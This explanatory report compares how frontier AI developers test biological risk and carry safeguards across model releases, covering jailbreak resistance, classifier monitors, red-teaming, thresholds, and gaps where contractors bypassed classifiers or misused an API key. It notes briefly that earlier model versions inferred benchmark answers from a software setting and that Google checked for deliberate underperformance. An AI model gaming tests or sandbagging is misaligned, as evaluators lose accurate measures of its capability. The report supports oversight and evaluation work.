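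The jump in the last two rows is less dramatic than it looks, because OpenAI had attacker models write the jailbreaks specifically to beat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly. Attacks designed against Astra would presumably succeed more often, so a resistance rate of 98% does not mean that a determined attacker fails 98% of the time. The improvement is still real. OpenAI tried to make the test fairer by taking half of the prompts from an attacker that it had not used in training, and Astra also improved in a separate test where unfamiliar attackers could adapt over several messages.

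GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the cheaper models that followed on 22 September, got the safeguards OpenAI had described for GPT-5.6, not the full Astra set. Both were also less resistant to jailbreaks than Astra, and 27% of the severe jailbreaks worked on Luna, 15 times Astra's rate. The monitor therefore has to catch more misuse on Luna, which is the cheapest model and the easiest to use in bulk.

OpenAI also changed the monitor. Astra's first stage uses an activation-based classifier alongside an updated version of the old topic classifier, and content flagged by either one goes to the second stage. This should raise the first stage's recall, since harmful text now has to get past both classifiers. The second stage is a specially trained reasoning model, which OpenAI found about as accurate as the one used for GPT-5.5. OpenAI also tested the two stages together on one set of difficult cases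 drawn from real traffic, its own investigations and artificial examples. This is better than multiplying recall figures from separate tests, which requires an assumption about how the stages interact.

OpenAI can now switch the model to a stricter setting for accounts that look risky, so that it declines more dual-use questions. On a test of that stricter boundary, the model answered safely 97.7% of the time. OpenAI can also add monitoring, invite the user to apply for trusted access, remove advanced biology features or ban the account. A biologist with an unusual research topic may therefore face several milder measures before losing an account.

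SecureBio tested Astra with its safeguards on, using BioTIER, a set of requests that it thinks a model should either refuse or allow. Astra refused 82.9% of the harmful requests, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. SecureBio had cautioned that when Sol did not refuse, its answers varied greatly in risk.

OpenAI used at least 200,000 hours of computing on A100-class chips to run automated attacks on Astra's biological and cybersecurity safeguards. It also retried old jailbreaks and found no material weakening of the safeguards against them. Four private red-teaming organisations could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. Those criteria required an attack to unlock forbidden help and leave the model competent enough to give it.

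### What the biology tests can still show

OpenAI based Astra's High classification on four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, because it believes a lack of this knowledge is one of the main barriers for a novice. Astra's training made it refuse so many questions that its unadjusted scores understated its knowledge, so OpenAI also calculated an upper estimate that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

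| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as correct | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology troubleshooting, with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% | 50.6% | 49.1% |
| ProtocolQA, errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% | 44.4% | 34.9% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% | 45.3% | 38.6% |

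Astra exceeds the threshold on three of the four tests if refusals are counted as correct. On the tacit-knowledge test, it would fall below the threshold if refusals were counted as wrong. The test has 60 questions, so Astra's scores work out to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. Counting all 16 refusals as correct is generous, but excluding them still puts Astra above the 80% threshold, with 38 of 44 correct (86%).

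OpenAI thinks two of the four tests may be saturated and is considering retiring them. Retiring them would leave the virology test, which Astra passed easily, and ProtocolQA, where it roughly matched the median PhD scientist. OpenAI called the High rating precautionary, as it had for ChatGPT agent more than a year earlier, and said that further laboratory trials with human participants might change the rating.

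SecureBio's results suggest that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol more in carrying out long tasks than in recalling biology. Without safeguards, Astra reproduced published biological AI models to 83% of their original performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On World-Class Biology, SecureBio's hardest knowledge test, Astra scored 61.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.6%. Question-and-answer tests may therefore miss some gains in capability.

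### Why OpenAI has not called any model Critical

OpenAI rates a model Critical in biology if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering cycle without human help. OpenAI has rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity but has not given any model that rating for biology.

The evidence comes mainly from four tests of biological design, three of them new with Astra. In each, the model has to predict laboratory results, and the three new tests use results from unpublished experiments.

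| Test | Threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Packaging of altered gene-therapy virus shells | at least 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.534 |
| Effects of mutations on a human protein | at least 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.273 |
| Cell entry by existing animal coronaviruses | at least 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.463 |
| Mutations in viruses that infect bacteria | at most 9.40 | 11.35 | 12.58 | 12.9 |

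No model crossed any threshold, and the scores did not rise steadily from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6. On the last test, where lower is better, both newer models did worse. OpenAI set the three new thresholds partly by surveying 14 outside experts and described them as preliminary. The tests support its decision well if designing something new is an unavoidable step, since a model that fails at that step cannot help an expert all the way to a new threat. They provide less evidence about whether a model could automate a laboratory, the other way of reaching Critical.

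OpenAI did not run these tests on GPT-6 Luna because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all four tests for the High level. Anthropic reasons the same way when it compares a smaller model with a stronger one it has already assessed. Skipping the tests was probably safe for Luna, which was well behind Sol.

OpenAI also retired two older tests for Critical capability. In one, the model had to pick out the single working protein from five candidates without being told how many worked. Astra scored 0%, although guessing one at random should succeed about a fifth of the time, so the score can't be a simple measure of biological knowledge. Some earlier versions of the model had worked out the number of correct answers from the name of a setting in the test software. The other test used software predictions as the correct answers, and OpenAI worried that a better model might merely learn to copy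 the software's mistakes.

OpenAI has started preparing for a model that does cross the threshold. It held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists and is developing four detailed scenarios to work out which safeguards such a model would need.

### Access for biologists

OpenAI was still building its trusted access programme when it released GPT-5. By the time of GPT-6.2 Astra, it was running one called Trusted Access for Biology Research. Before admitting an organisation, OpenAI checks its identity, intended use and oversight, and it keeps monitoring the organisation afterwards.

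The programme covers OpenAI's main models. On 30 October 2026 the company also published the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) for a life sciences model. The addendum covers eight biological risk tests, including all four design tests for Critical, along with the model's safeguards and access rules. OpenAI was right to run the tests again for this model, because extra training in biology could raise the abilities they measure.

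### AI Lab Watch's objections, a year later

The most detailed outside criticism of the original evidence came a week after ChatGPT agent's release. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* rated OpenAI's work as similar in quality to Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's and better than any other AI company's, but found several weak points. OpenAI does not appear to have responded to them directly, though its later system cards address some of them.

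One complaint was that outsiders could not tell which test results would concern OpenAI. The company now publishes an indicative threshold for each test, which is a clear improvement. But the thresholds also strengthen a related objection from AI Lab Watch, which pointed out that o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties and that OpenAI had never explained why o3 did not count as dangerous. SecureBio measured o3 at 42.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, above the 31% threshold OpenAI now sets for its version of that test. That result alone would not have settled o3's classification.

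AI Lab Watch also doubted that OpenAI had drawn out its models' full abilities. The GPT-5 results partly supported this doubt. SecureBio tested a helpful-only version, which should have been at least as forthcoming as the released model, but it scored lower on the Virology Capabilities Test (37.7% against 41.4%) and much lower on the human pathogen test (42.9% against 53.7%). The way OpenAI made that version had apparently made it less capable. For Astra, OpenAI tested both versions on three of the four tests for Critical and based its decision on the better result, which is a reasonable remedy.

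AI Lab Watch most doubted the assumption that users would be unable to jailbreak the system persistently. Later evidence on this is mixed. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 resisted very few of the jailbreaks that OpenAI's attacker models designed, though only when the monitor was off. Astra resisted nearly all of them. AI Lab Watch also expected banned users to open new accounts. OpenAI had measures against this from the beginning, but it has not published how often they work.

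The last complaint was that OpenAI had not said whether its protection of model weights met its own standard for a High-capability model. For Astra, OpenAI described more controls, such as encrypting the model's files and isolating high-risk research from other networks. It still did not say plainly whether these controls meet the standard.

### The refusals that went missing in GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. Both are rated High for biology and Critical for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

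OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests used for the High and Critical decisions from additional assessments included only for information. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several new exploratory tests of skills that the older tests missed. In Bio-Probe, which uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, the model estimates how likely each experiment is to support a given hypothesis. In EUREKA-Bench, it has to invent new methods in computational biology, which are graded separately for novelty and accuracy. The research company Sequitur tested how much of a simulated laboratory project, using harmless organisms, the model could complete alone. This test is the most relevant to the part of the Critical definition that the design tests leave out.

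SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several versions of the model with different protections switched off. SecureBio found no distinct step up in biological ability. But an early version without the external classifiers rarely refused on a benchmark about evading DNA-synthesis screening. Earlier OpenAI models tested the same way, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused.

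SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated model versions on 6 November. After the report, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request on the task. Versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the gap would not have exposed ordinary users even if nobody had noticed it.

The external safeguards worked in GPT-6.2 Astra, but the safeguard trained into the model did not carry over from GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI could easily have missed this if it had relied on GPT-6 Astra's excellent refusal scores from two months earlier, or if it had given SecureBio only the finished product, in which the classifiers would have made both versions look equally safe.

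## How did Google DeepMind carry its mitigations from one Gemini model to the next?

Google DeepMind kept biological mitigations on its later Gemini models without carrying over the finding that had led it to introduce them. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold in August 2025. In November, Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro under a revised framework and found it below the threshold, but left mitigations in place as a precaution. At Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, a new model inherited the older model's classification, which required the safeguards.

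### Alerts and the safety buffer

Google runs its early-warning evaluations before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. For biology, these include multiple-choice tests, open-ended questions and expert red-teaming. Specialists weigh the results together.

The alert threshold is needed because Google does not fully test every version, and an improved one might pass the CCL between assessments. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes the gap between the two levels as a "safety buffer". If a frontier model stays under the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular test will reach the CCL. That assumption is safe only if the gap is large enough:

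distance from alert threshold to CCL ≥ capability gain per month × months between tests

Google's framework gives no figures for these quantities, but it allows Google to test more often or adjust the alert thresholds if progress gets too fast for the buffer.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical capability level (CCL) and draws up a response plan. Most plans involve adding mitigations. Under version 3.1 of Google's framework, the plan may also include changing the alert threshold if Google judges that the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable. Changing a threshold that triggers too early is sensible, but outsiders may find the change hard to assess because Google both sets the threshold and decides whether it triggered too early.

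OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as if it had crossed the threshold and applied the full High safeguards. Google has a similar category for models that "cannot rule out being at the CCL", which it mitigates accordingly, and it placed Deep Think in that category. The two approaches differ for models that Google is more confident are below the CCL. Under version 3.1 of Google's framework, a model that reaches none of the capability levels counts as an acceptable risk, because it should lack the capabilities to contribute much to serious harm. Google has still protected such models, but the framework does not specify how strong that protection should be.

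Google's approach has the advantage of distinguishing a suspected capability from a confirmed one, which OpenAI's High label does not do. The disadvantage is that Google's mitigations depend more on its own discretion from one release to the next.

### From Deep Think to Gemini 3 Pro

The table below shows Google's findings for CBRN uplift level 1 and how it described the mitigations each time.

| Model | Date | Alert threshold reached? | CCL reached? | What Google published about mitigations |
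| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | Yes | Undecided at launch, later no | A new description of each layer |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | No | No | A new but more general description |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | No | No | They continue; details in the Gemini 3 Pro report |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | Yes | No | They continue, with updates it did not describe |
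| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | Not stated | Unlikely | Recently strengthened, without details |

Deep Think scored higher than the next best Gemini model on every multiple-choice benchmark Google reported, including an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Its answers to open-ended questions were often more detailed than those of earlier models, but they did not consistently get past all the key obstacles in an attack. Google ran these tests without the mitigations, which is the right way to measure what the model could do if those mitigations failed.

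The Deep Think card also has the fullest account of biological mitigations of any Gemini document up to 3.8 Flash. Besides the interventions and human review already described, Google limited how many requests a user could make, which slows anyone trying to extract information piece by piece. It could also disable the accounts of people whom reviewers found seriously misusing the model. Its red teams tested the defences against both universal jailbreaks and jailbreaks written for a single question.

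Google revised its framework in September, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applied the new version two months later. The report also resolved the open question about Deep Think, stating that further analysis had confirmed that the older model did not reach the CCL. Google gave no details of that analysis.

| Evidence on Gemini 3 Pro | Finding |
| --- | --- |
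| Multiple-choice tests | Significantly better on LAB-Bench; no significant change on the Virology Capabilities Test |
| Open-ended questions | Accurate, but little that was new compared with the web and too little detail to act on |
| Expert red-teaming | Minimal uplift over the web in all four CBRN domains, mostly by saving time |
| Outside testing, chemical and biological | Saved time for trained users; minimal and sometimes negative value for others |
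| Outside testing, radiological and nuclear | "Moderate" potential for misuse, the second of four grades |
| Laboratory trial with novices | Preliminary results from an earlier Gemini model, without figures |

Google ran its full set of tests on a slightly earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro and did limited checks on the final version. Google found no reason in those checks to repeat the full assessment.

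The laboratory trial tested whether a model's advice helps people do physical work, which was the largest gap in the other tests. Panoplia Laboratories ran the randomized trial, which compared novices who had language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a group that had only the internet. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, coordinated the trial and paid part of the cost. Google called the preliminary results a useful signal but did not report them, so readers cannot judge how reassuring they are.

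The red-teaming results are harder to reconcile, because experts estimated that Deep Think gave substantial help with some parts of an attack and that Gemini 3 Pro gave minimal help, even though Gemini 3 Pro did as well or better on the benchmarks above. One likely reason is that Google assessed the two models differently. It asked the Deep Think experts how much more likely an attacker would be to succeed and how much time the attacker would save. For Gemini 3 Pro, experts compared the model's answers at each stage with what the internet alone offered, and Google then considered whether the difference would add expected harm at severe scale.

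The new question is arguably more relevant, since a model that only saves time on public material may not make a catastrophe much more likely. But between the two assessments Google changed the model, the red-teaming method and the threshold, so nobody outside the company can tell whether Gemini 3 Pro would have reached the alert threshold that Deep Think reached. Google could have answered that by assessing both models under both versions of the framework.

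Google's description of its mitigations also became vaguer. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google wrote that its guardrails "may include" filters on queries, fine-tuning and processing of inputs. The section on mitigations does not mention request limits, human review of flagged conversations or account closures. Google had probably not abandoned these measures, but readers could confirm that only some of Deep Think's protections had carried over. The report did add a rough distinction between answers Google tries to prevent, which give concrete help with an attack, and answers it tries to allow, which are abstract, generic or easily found in a textbook.

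### Testing the strongest mode

Gemini 3 Flash, part of Google's line of faster, cheaper models, came out in December 2025. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), Google relied on its assessment of Gemini 3 Pro because Flash was less capable. Anthropic and OpenAI also compare their smaller models to more capable ones in this way.

Gemini 3.1 Pro needed more care because it improved on Gemini 3 Pro. Google gave it a full evaluation in February 2026 and tested its biological abilities in Deep Think mode. Google was more careful than OpenAI, which relied on results from the standard version of GPT-5.5 for GPT-5.5 Pro.

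Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed below the alert threshold, but Google's wording suggests that the margin was shrinking. Google had described Gemini 3 Pro's information as accurate and "occasionally actionable". It said Gemini 3.1 Pro could provide "highly accurate and actionable" information but left out enough of the critical stages that Google did not expect it to help attackers significantly. The model card has no CBRN scores, so this wording is the main public evidence of the change. Google wrote only that it continued to deploy mitigations and referred readers to the report on the previous model.

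### What Tracked Capability Levels change

On 17 April 2026, Google published version 3.1 of its framework, which introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) below the CCLs. The CBRN CCL covers severe harm. A model reaches the CBRN TCL if the help it gives attackers with low to medium resources creates a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm".

A TCL marks a level of danger that Google wants to manage in its own right, whereas an alert threshold indicates that a later model may reach the CCL. Once a model reaches the CBRN TCL, Google has to develop safeguards for its external release, test how robust they are, and have an internal governance body accept the remaining risk. At the CCL, Google also has to write a safety case.

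Before April, Google protected Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro as a precaution. Under the April update, Google's own rules would require suitable mitigations for any later model that reached the TCL, which gives it a firmer reason to carry mitigations forward. The update also raised the recommended security for models at the CCL, adding measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals, but recommended no specific level for the CBRN TCL.

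Under version 3.1, a material gain in capability also no longer requires a new assessment of a later version of a model unless the gain could undermine Google's reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Google can therefore avoid repeating biological tests when a model gets better at an unrelated task such as editing video. But it now has to judge how a new ability might affect the risk before it runs the full tests that would measure that effect.

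Google may also consider competitors when deciding whether its mitigations are good enough. If another company's public model is equally capable and less well protected, Google can conclude that releasing its own model adds little risk. That conclusion is reasonable, because an attacker would probably choose the less protected model. But if every developer reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them.

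In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI welcomed the TCLs as an earlier layer of risk management and suggested that other companies consider them. The researcher's main objection to the CBRN version was that Google never explains where significant harm ends and severe harm begins, even though the two levels differ only in that word.

### The second alert

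Google built Gemini 3.7 Flash on 3.6 Flash and released it in August 2026. It was the first Gemini 3 model in the table to reach the CBRN alert threshold. When Deep Think set off the first alert a year earlier, only Ultra subscribers could use it. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which set off the second, was available to developers at an introductory price of $0.75 per million input tokens.

*Gemini 3.7 Flash* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that in expert red-teaming, the model gave a modest advantage over the web on average. In both scenarios tested, however, some experts got accurate and actionable information for every stage of an attack. Google still ruled out "with reasonable confidence" that the model had reached the Critical Capability Level (CCL), because the average scores were modest and the model supplied certain details only when an expert steered it towards them.

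The second reason is weaker than it looks, because Google's CCL also covers trained biologists with little money, who could do some of that steering themselves. The average can also hide a few very successful attempts. On the other hand, the red-teamers could recognise which answers were correct and worth pursuing, which many real attackers could not do. Google's conclusion is plausible, but the published evidence is not enough to confirm it.

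Google also ruled out that the model had reached the TCL. Its framework places alert thresholds only "marginally" before the CCLs, and TCLs at a lower level of risk, so a model that set off the CCL alert might be expected to have already passed the TCL. Google did not explain the discrepancy. Perhaps the alert depended on the model's best results and the TCL decision on its overall results, or perhaps the two levels involve different scenarios.

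Because the model was below the TCL, the new rules did not require Google to put it through the TCL safeguards process, but Google still released it with updated CBRN safeguards. The card does not describe the update, and Google's launch post, *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash*, adds only that the safeguards still allow beneficial uses. Google promised a fuller framework report "shortly".

Gemini 3.8 Flash followed about three weeks later. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) refers readers to the 3.7 Flash card for more on the safety assessment. Google found no material gain over 3.7 Flash in the areas its framework covers and concluded that the new model was unlikely to reach any TCL or CCL.

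The safety buffer alone could not justify that conclusion. Google can use it to assume that the next models will stay below the CCL only if the last fully tested model was below the alert threshold, and Gemini 3.7 Flash was not. The conclusion therefore depended on the comparison between 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, but Google published no CBRN results from it. Google also did not state in the card whether 3.8 Flash remained at the alert threshold, although a model with similar abilities presumably would.

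Closely related Gemini models do not always behave the same way in general safety tests. In automated tests, the rate of policy violations in languages other than English was 5.4 percentage points higher for 3.8 Flash than for 3.7 Flash. These tests cover ordinary harmful content, not weapons, and Google found that the flagged answers it reviewed were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. The results are still a reason to check biological refusals separately.

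### A longer report for Gemini 4

Google announced the next generation, Gemini 4 Argon, in a post on 30 September 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). The first users were vetted cyber defenders in Google's Fairwind Program (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*).

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long, with about 12 pages on CBRN capabilities. The Gemini 3 Pro report was 25 pages. In the new report, Google assesses the CCL and the TCL separately and includes a section on whether the model noticed the tests and deliberately underperformed. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google used automated checks for deliberate underperformance in every domain but described manual checks only for AI research and misalignment.

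Google's reporting on safeguards changed more. Google covered the testing of Gemini 3 Pro's mitigations in two short paragraphs, but devoted eight pages to mitigations in the Argon report, with separate parts on coverage, how Google rates the severity of a jailbreak, and resistance to attacks involving chemical and biological harm. The Argon report also describes monitoring after launch and account enforcement, which the mitigations section of the Gemini 3 Pro report left out. This format is much closer to those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Biology still gets only about a page on coverage and another on resistance to attack.

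### How much can outsiders learn?

The documents for the Gemini 3 models are more useful for judging capabilities than safeguards. They describe which kinds of test Google ran and why it thought a model fell short of a threshold, but not what share of dangerous biological requests the safeguards catch, how much work a successful jailbreak takes, or how quickly Google fixes one. By contrast, OpenAI published recall figures for both stages of its monitor in July 2025, and Anthropic has published counts of the serious weaknesses its red-teamers found.

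In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google said that outside testing had "confirmed the effectiveness" of its approach to assessing and mitigating risk, but gave no number that would let readers check this. The model cards for 3.7 and 3.8 Flash both list continuing work on jailbreak resistance under known limitations, which is slight evidence against that claim.

Criticism of Google's reporting predates its biological safeguards. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, which critics considered a breach of commitments made to the US government and at an international summit. The AI Agent Index, an outside survey, noted that Google gave no absolute numbers for that model's tests against its usage policies. Google still reports many such results only as changes from the previous model, so readers can't tell whether a one-percentage-point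 rise in violations started from 1% or from 30%.

Google DeepMind says on its safety page that its safety reports contain full results and mitigation plans. In July 2026 the page listed only the Gemini 3 Pro report, although Google DeepMind's *Model cards* already listed at least four other Gemini 3 language models.

*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an independent analysis that draws on the Gemini 3 Pro report among other material, proposes a test for such reports. A reader should be able to follow the argument from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the mitigations, and finally to the remaining risk. For biology, the Gemini 3 Pro report connects measured behaviour to a safety claim reasonably well. The argument becomes hard to follow at the mitigations, because Google describes them only in general terms and does not estimate how much risk they remove.

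The GovAI researcher also complained that version 3.1 is unclear about how Google makes decisions. It says that Google may involve outside experts as needed, but does not specify when or what they will see. It also does not name who can block a release or explain what happens when internal teams disagree. The researcher suggested that Google publish something like Anthropic's risk reports, which assess the overall level of risk.

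Google has explained some of its omissions. It withheld the details of Deep Think's threat models to prevent misuse, since they would show an attacker which steps matter most. Under its framework, if a model reaches a CCL and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google aims to inform the relevant governments, subject to confidentiality and the protection of proprietary information, but it makes no similar commitment to inform the public.

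The risk of misuse is a convincing reason to withhold threat models and the wording of successful jailbreaks, but a much weaker reason to withhold overall detection rates or the number of hours red-teamers needed. Those figures would give an attacker little practical help, and without them nobody outside Google could tell whether the "updated safeguards" on Gemini 3.7 Flash were stronger than those on Deep Think.

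## Which users and access routes did the safeguards not reach?

Red-teaming measures how well a classifier works on the traffic that goes through it. From May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not cover any traffic on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with Claude and rate its answers. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report. Neither OpenAI nor Google has disclosed a comparable failure of its own biological safeguards. Anthropic had also exempted some other users from the classifiers, and some scientists got help with risky biology that the classifiers were never designed to stop.

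### Eleven months on the contractor platforms

About 50,000 people had this access and generated some 133 million exchanges, about 2,660 each. According to The Next Web, the vast majority could hold open-ended conversations instead of only rating preset answers. Outside vendors vetted them, and many vendors had no screening that could have stopped even an attacker with basic technical training. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, for example as a red-teamer.

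The cause was a setting, meant only for Anthropic's internal use, that switched off both blocking and the logging of flagged traffic. The platforms therefore produced no alerts, just as they would have if nobody had asked anything dangerous. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an analysis on the blog yage.ai, recommends separating the two functions so that logging continues when blocking is off. With logging still on, Anthropic could have noticed within days that it was answering requests its classifiers should have stopped.

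The gap persisted across successive models because it was in the platforms rather than in any one model. Anthropic launched six ASL-3 models between May 2025 and February 2026, from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.6, and any of them that contractors used on these platforms ran without the blocking classifiers. Testing each new model more thoroughly would not have helped, because bug bounty participants attack a model with its classifiers on, so their results cannot reveal a route where the classifiers are off.

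Anthropic had a process that might have caught this. In its February risk report, it said it periodically listed its deployed models across products and services and assessed whether it could still provide the promised protections on each. But Anthropic later admitted that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

In a footnote to its February report, Anthropic wrote that if its output classifiers went down and Claude answered harmful questions as a result, it would consider this somewhat worse than a period in which a universal jailbreak was available. It expected such periods to be rare, but when the report came out, the classifiers had been off on the contractor platforms for about nine months. Anthropic had allowed for public jailbreaks on at most one day in five to ten, whereas contractors had not needed a jailbreak to get past the classifiers on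 any day since the first ASL-3 launch. This comparison is a little unfair, because anyone can use a public jailbreak, while only people hired by a vendor could use the platforms. Claude's refusal training also presumably still worked there.

### How Anthropic searched the transcripts

Anthropic still had the raw conversations, so it could look for misuse afterwards. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to check everything people had typed during the affected period for harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, 378 came from red-teaming exercises, and the remaining 62 came from neither.

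Staff read all 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found a handful of conversations that might be dual-use, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and, under its threat model, an attacker would need help over weeks or months.

That conclusion is probably right, but the search was weakest among transcripts that looked like red-teaming, where Anthropic had the most reason to look. It had named red-teaming as a job through which an attacker could have got access, and an attacker in that job would have produced transcripts like these. Staff read 30 of the 378 that were flagged, or about 8%. Even if all 30 were harmless, a random sample of that size could easily miss a few dangerous conversations, and the other 348 could include up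 to about 35 of them at the usual 95% confidence level. One specialist could have read the rest in a few days.

The shortness of the conversations also does not rule out a long project. A contractor who had thousands of exchanges over several months could have spread one over many short conversations that each looked minor. Searching each contractor's whole history would test for this better than scoring transcripts one at a time.

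### Why "very low" became "low"

Anthropic has retroactively raised its February rating of the risk its models posed related to known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". It had not found any cases of harm when it made the change.

The revision makes sense because the rating estimates what could have happened under the protections in place, and those were weaker than Anthropic had believed. The company also wrote that the discovery pointed to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Mowshowitz thinks this is the right worry. If someone claimed to have got around the classifiers, he would see a good chance that they had avoided them entirely, without any jailbreak. If he is right, figures from bug bounties leave out an important part of the risk, however carefully Anthropic collects them.

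The August report also changes the risk of misalignment, the danger that a model itself acts against its developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes this change to recent cybersecurity incidents. Much of the press coverage led with it, and it is easy to confuse with the biological revision, which rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes as a "quiet retroactive downgrade".

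Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have checked its account of the gap. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can request an outside review of a risk report, but it had not done so for this one. Anthropic said it disclosed its failures partly to prompt other developers to look for similar gaps. Neither OpenAI nor Google has published the results of any such search.

### The contractors who reached Mythos Preview

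In April 2026 Anthropic received an outside tip about a separate problem with the same kind of contractor. A few people at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model, and were using models outside their assigned work. One of those models was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public.

The route was open for several weeks. For about two of them, people could use it to reach Mythos Preview with no blocking by biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took model weights or customer data. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk to be low. Mowshowitz agrees that the contractors were probably not working on biological weapons, and would worry much more that someone was collecting the model's answers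 to train a competitor.

Anthropic deserves credit for responding within 90 minutes of the tip, but the unauthorised use had already gone on for weeks. The incident also weakens the idea that Anthropic can manage a dangerous model's risk by limiting who has it. Anthropic chose the first partners for Mythos Preview, but the contractors worked for vendors whose screening it later described as inadequate.

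### Exemptions that Anthropic grants on purpose

Anthropic's plan to exempt legitimate users from the classifiers dates to October 2024, when the company described vetting as a "compensating control", meaning that it would scrutinize customers more closely when it relaxed the safeguards. The February report shows how far Anthropic had carried out this plan by early 2026.

| Who used Claude without blocking classifiers | Number of people | Who checked them |
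| --- | --- | --- |
| A major life sciences company | Up to 10,000 | Anthropic, by manual review |
| Users of Claude Gov | No fixed limit | The US government, through security clearances |
| Other exempt users | A few hundred | Anthropic, by manual review |
| Contractors on the feedback platforms, by mistake | About 50,000 | Outside vendors |

The accidental exemption was about five times the size of the largest deliberate one for a company, and came with much weaker checks.

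Claude Gov runs on Amazon's cloud for classified work. Its users must hold a US Secret or Top Secret clearance and work from approved locations on isolated government networks. Anthropic is willing to serve as many of these users as it has capacity for, and it noted that millions of people hold such clearances. The government vets people more thoroughly than a software company could, and continues to vet them after they are cleared. But it is judging whether they can be trusted with secrets, and most people with a clearance have no professional need for unfiltered answers about biology. Anthropic applies a stricter test of need to its large commercial customers.

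Until November 2025, a large organisation's exemption covered everyone in it. From 19 November, Anthropic granted exemptions to individual employees who could show that they needed one, while continuing to review the organisation's security. The change limits the damage from a careless or malicious employee, or from a stolen login, because most accounts at the organisation no longer have unfiltered access. In the same month Anthropic began to consider whether an organisation's activities, or its planned use of Claude, could substantially increase the overall risk of harm, since a customer can be honest about its identity and still be doing research that Anthropic would rather not speed up.

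Anthropic considered it unlikely, "though not implausible", that an attacker would get help through one of these exemptions, by passing the vetting or by stealing a trusted customer's API key. It monitors how exempt customers use Claude and pays outside firms to watch for leaked keys, especially from exempt organisations. In February it expected to grant more exemptions over time, and it has since opened the Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists.

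### Does every cloud block the same content?

Anthropic's batch tests send identical prompts to Claude on Anthropic's own service, Amazon's cloud and Google's cloud, which can reveal a classifier that works on one and fails on another. If a classifier update fails on one cloud, for example, that cloud will let through prompts that the other two services block, so engineers know where to look.

This kind of comparison works well for finding inconsistencies between the three services, but it cannot find a weakness they all share. If the new classifier misses a certain kind of request on all three, the results will still match.

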